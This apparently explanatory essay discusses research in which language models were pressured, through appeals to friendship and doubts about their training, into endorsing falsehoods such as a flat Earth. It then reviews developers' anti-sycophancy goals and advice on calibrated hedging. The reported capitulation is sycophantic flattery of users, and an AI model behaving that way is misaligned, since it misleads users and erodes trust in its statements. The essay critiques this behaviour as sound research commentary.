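Every model eventually gave in. The older ones usually did so within three to eight turns, and appeals to friendship were enough to persuade all eight. DeepSeek's reasoning model said the Earth was flat after the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". The newer models mostly resisted such appeals but were vulnerable to doubts about their standing. They admitted that their confidence only reflected their training, applied that admission to the fact under discussion, and then withdrew the fact. The most resistant models gave in only after the researchers had also critiqued their style of argument.

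"Gave way" here means either endorsing the falsehood or openly suspending judgement, because Sokol and colleagues counted both as failures. They don't report how often each happened. Suspending judgement about whether the Earth is flat is a mistake, but a much smaller one than saying that it is flat.

They also ran every test five times and counted a failure if it occurred in any run, which is a strict criterion. If a model gave in during only one conversation in ten, and the conversations were independent, it would have a 41% chance of failing at least one of five runs. Over all 25 conversations about the five truths, the chance of at least one failure would be 93%. The researchers used a setting that makes a model's answers vary as little as possible, so the runs were probably not independent, and the real figures could be lower. The paper is also inconsistent about whether conversations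 ran for all 20 turns or stopped at the first failure. The results show that these models could be argued out of plain truths, but not that it happened often.

Sokol and colleagues did not compare the models with people either. After a class on Descartes, many first-year philosophy students will say they can't be certain they have hands, but they go on acting as if they do. Sokol and colleagues predict that people would admit more often than models that they couldn't answer the argument, and keep the belief anyway. They add that no model did this at the point where it gave way, but that is true by definition, since a model that kept the belief would not have counted as giving way.

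Still, the prediction describes what a model ought to do. It can admit that it has no independent proof that its training data were sound, and add that the user has given it no reason to think the data were wrong about the shape of the Earth. If a model says it knows something and then backs down only because a user keeps insisting, the next listener has little reason to trust what it says. The improvement between October and February suggests that training can help, and developers have released stronger models since.

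### What developers ask for

Developers have said they want models to stand firm under this kind of pressure. Sokol and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that it trained GPT-5 to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to agree with users just to please them. Anthropic says it tested its Claude 4.5 models for sycophancy over several turns of conversation and later trained Claude Opus 4.7 on artificial examples of users pushing back.

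Marchal and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research ask for more than firmness. Their paper is research, not company policy. They want models to prove their competence in each field before people depend on them there, to be honest about the limits of what they know, and to distinguish established facts from inferences, opinions and speculation. They also want models to be willing to revise their views. A model can do this and still stand firm, as long as it changes its mind because of evidence and not someone's persistence.

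Their most demanding proposal is an audit trail. If a user asks, the model should be able to explain how it reached a conclusion, chose its sources and weighed conflicting evidence, and what would change its conclusion. A model that has just searched the web could do most of this, if it accurately reports what it did, but a model answering from its weights can't. An invented audit trail would be worse than none, so a model in that position should say that it is answering from memory and suggest where to check.

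### Wording an answer

DeVilling suggests matching the wording to the model's confidence. Above 90%, the model would simply state the answer. Between 60% and 80%, it would add that it isn't certain, and below 60% it would begin by saying that it isn't confident. (The suggestion leaves out answers between 80% and 90%.)

It is much better for a model to hedge only the answers it is unsure of than to hedge all of them or none. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 90 are right. If it hedges all of them or none, the reader can't tell which ten are wrong. If it hedges only 15, and eight of those are wrong, then more than half of the hedged answers are wrong but only two of the other 85 are, so the reader knows which answers to check.

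But a level of confidence doesn't tell her how to check them. A model might be 70% confident about a rare fact, a disputed one and a recent one, and she would need to do something different about each. Suitable answers from a model without search might look like this:

| Kind of claim | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Common fact | "Canberra is the capital of Australia." |
| Rare fact | "I think Harold Tunks was born on 9 March 1931, but I'm often wrong about the birthdays of people who weren't famous. An obituary or a birth certificate would settle it." |
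| Disputed fact | "Guidebooks usually give the mountain's height as 2,140 metres, but technical surveys give 2,410. I'd trust the surveys." |
| Recent fact | "Anthony Albanese was prime minister of Australia when my training data ended. That may have changed, so check a news site." |
| Quotation | "I remember Austin writing 'Enough is enough' in *Other Minds*, but check the text before you quote it." |

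A model doesn't need to hedge a common geographical fact, because hedging would suggest a doubt it has no reason for. If the user asks how it knows, it can say that the fact appears in many independent sources and that any atlas will confirm it, but it shouldn't claim to remember reading one.

For the rare fact, the model gives a concrete reason for doubt and names the kind of document that would remove it. This wording is suitable only if the model is reasonably confident. If it would give a different date on another attempt, it should just say it doesn't know.

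When surveyors and guidebooks give different heights for a mountain, telling the reader which kinds of source disagree is more useful than giving a single figure with "probably" in front of it. The model can still favor the surveyors' figure, since guidebook writers mostly don't measure mountains.

A model's answer about who is prime minister may have been beyond doubt when the model was trained, with thousands of documents supporting it. But agreement among old documents is no evidence about what has happened since, so the answer should include the date of the information, even if the model's confidence is high.

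Quotations are the only claims here that always need a named source, because quoting someone includes the claim that they said those words. Quotations also have to be exact, and a model can reproduce an idea correctly but get two or three words wrong. If it can't name the writer, it can still give the idea in its own words.
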